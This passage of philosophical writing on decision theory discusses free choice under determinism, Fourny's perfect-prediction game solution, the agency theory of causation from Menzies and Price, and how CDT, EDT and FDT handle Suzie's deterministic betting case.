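Standard game theory uses a version of this idea when it holds the other players' choices fixed while one player considers changing hers. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) calls the assumption that agents decide independently a strong definition of free choice, and keeps only the weaker requirement that an agent could have acted otherwise. The players in its model predict each other correctly in every possible world, so if one player had chosen differently, the others would have anticipated it.

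Fourny solves such a game by repeatedly eliminating outcomes that give a player less than she can guarantee herself. In Fourny's prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting guarantees at least 1, which eliminates the two outcomes in which someone gets 0. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain, so cooperating now guarantees 2, which eliminates mutual defection. Some games have no such solution. When one exists, it is unique, and no other outcome would benefit one player without harming another.

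According to Fourny, the independence assumption also appears in physics. Theorems that rule out deterministic extensions of quantum theory assume that physicists choose their measurements independently.

Fourny's model shows that people can reason about what to choose without treating their choices as independent. But its players' choices match because the players predict each other, and determinism alone doesn't ensure such prediction. The past could determine what two strangers do without either's action helping to predict the other's.

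On a second reading, a choice is free if it follows from the agent's own deliberation. Kment suggests something like this in reply to Joyce, asking whether the past could determine an act by determining that the agent genuinely decides on it. Suzie can be free in this sense. On the first reading, CDT would not have to advise her, but it would not have to advise anyone else in a deterministic world either. Ahmed can leave open what freedom is, because he needs only the claim that decision theory should advise people on the choices they actually face, whether or not determinism is true.

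### Causation from the deliberating agent's viewpoint

All these replies accept that Suzie's choice does not affect whether P is true. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed a theory of causation that puts this in doubt. As Ahmed describes it, B causally depends on A if the correlation between them would remain even if a free agent directly controlled A.

Susan's smoking fails this test because, if a coin toss decided who smoked, smokers would have the lesion no more often than anyone else. Now suppose a coin toss decides which bet each person takes. If determinism is true, the past also determines how the coin lands, so everyone who takes Bet 1 still loses and everyone who takes Bet 2 still wins. A randomised trial would have given Nora and Ruth the numbers that CDT needs, but in the betting case it gives the numbers that EDT uses. On the agency theory, P therefore depends causally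 on what Suzie does, and CDT recommends Bet 2.

Ahmed objects that every act would then influence every past event that determined it, and he doubts that such a theory is about causation at all. He says that anyone who disagrees should conclude that everything we do affects the distant past.

Price defends a related view in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011). Lewis thought that part of what makes something a chance is that knowing it should guide a person's confidence. Price similarly says that part of what makes a belief causal is that it constrains the conditional probabilities EDT uses. If an act really is evidence for an outcome from the standpoint of the person deciding, she should regard the case as one of strange causation, not as one where the act is evidence for the outcome without causing it. On this view, EDT and CDT describe the same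 thing from the inside and the outside. Price recommends taking one box in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem and both in more realistic ones.

Price expects specialists to suspect a verbal trick, and in Newcomb's problem the suspicion is reasonable. Two-boxers distinguish evidence from influence, and a new definition of "cause" doesn't show that the distinction is unimportant. The proposal is stronger in Suzie's case, because no way of choosing her bet, even a random one, would break the correlation. It still requires causation to be tied to agency. The philosopher Michael Dummett questioned that tie in a passage that Price discusses in *The Practical arrow*, suggesting that creatures who observed the world but never acted in it would still notice the difference between causes and effects.

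### Suzie's decision procedure in the model

A model that includes Suzie's decision procedure has the following form:

past → beliefs and desires → decision → act

Suzie isn't wasting her time by deliberating, since the past determines her act by way of her reasoning. But this doesn't rescue CDT. When Susan knew her own beliefs and desires, they screened off her act from the lesion, so a more accurate model removed the correlation. Nothing screens off Suzie's act from P, because P is true exactly when her procedure leads her to lower her hand, so a more accurate model shows a perfect correlation. Until she has finished deliberating, each act is conclusive evidence about P. Once she knows the result, the act she rejected has a probability of zero.

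FDT sets the output of her procedure, so its advice depends on whether P changes with that output. It seems to, because P concerns what the past leads to, and the past leads to her act through this procedure. However, Ahmed points out that whether P is true could depend only on the state of a single electron in 10 million BC. If Billy offered bets on that electron directly, the payoffs would be the same, but the electron isn't running or modelling Suzie's reasoning as a predictor might. To suppose a different output, she would have to suppose either that the electron was in a different state or that the laws failed, and she can't tell which from a description of her procedure.
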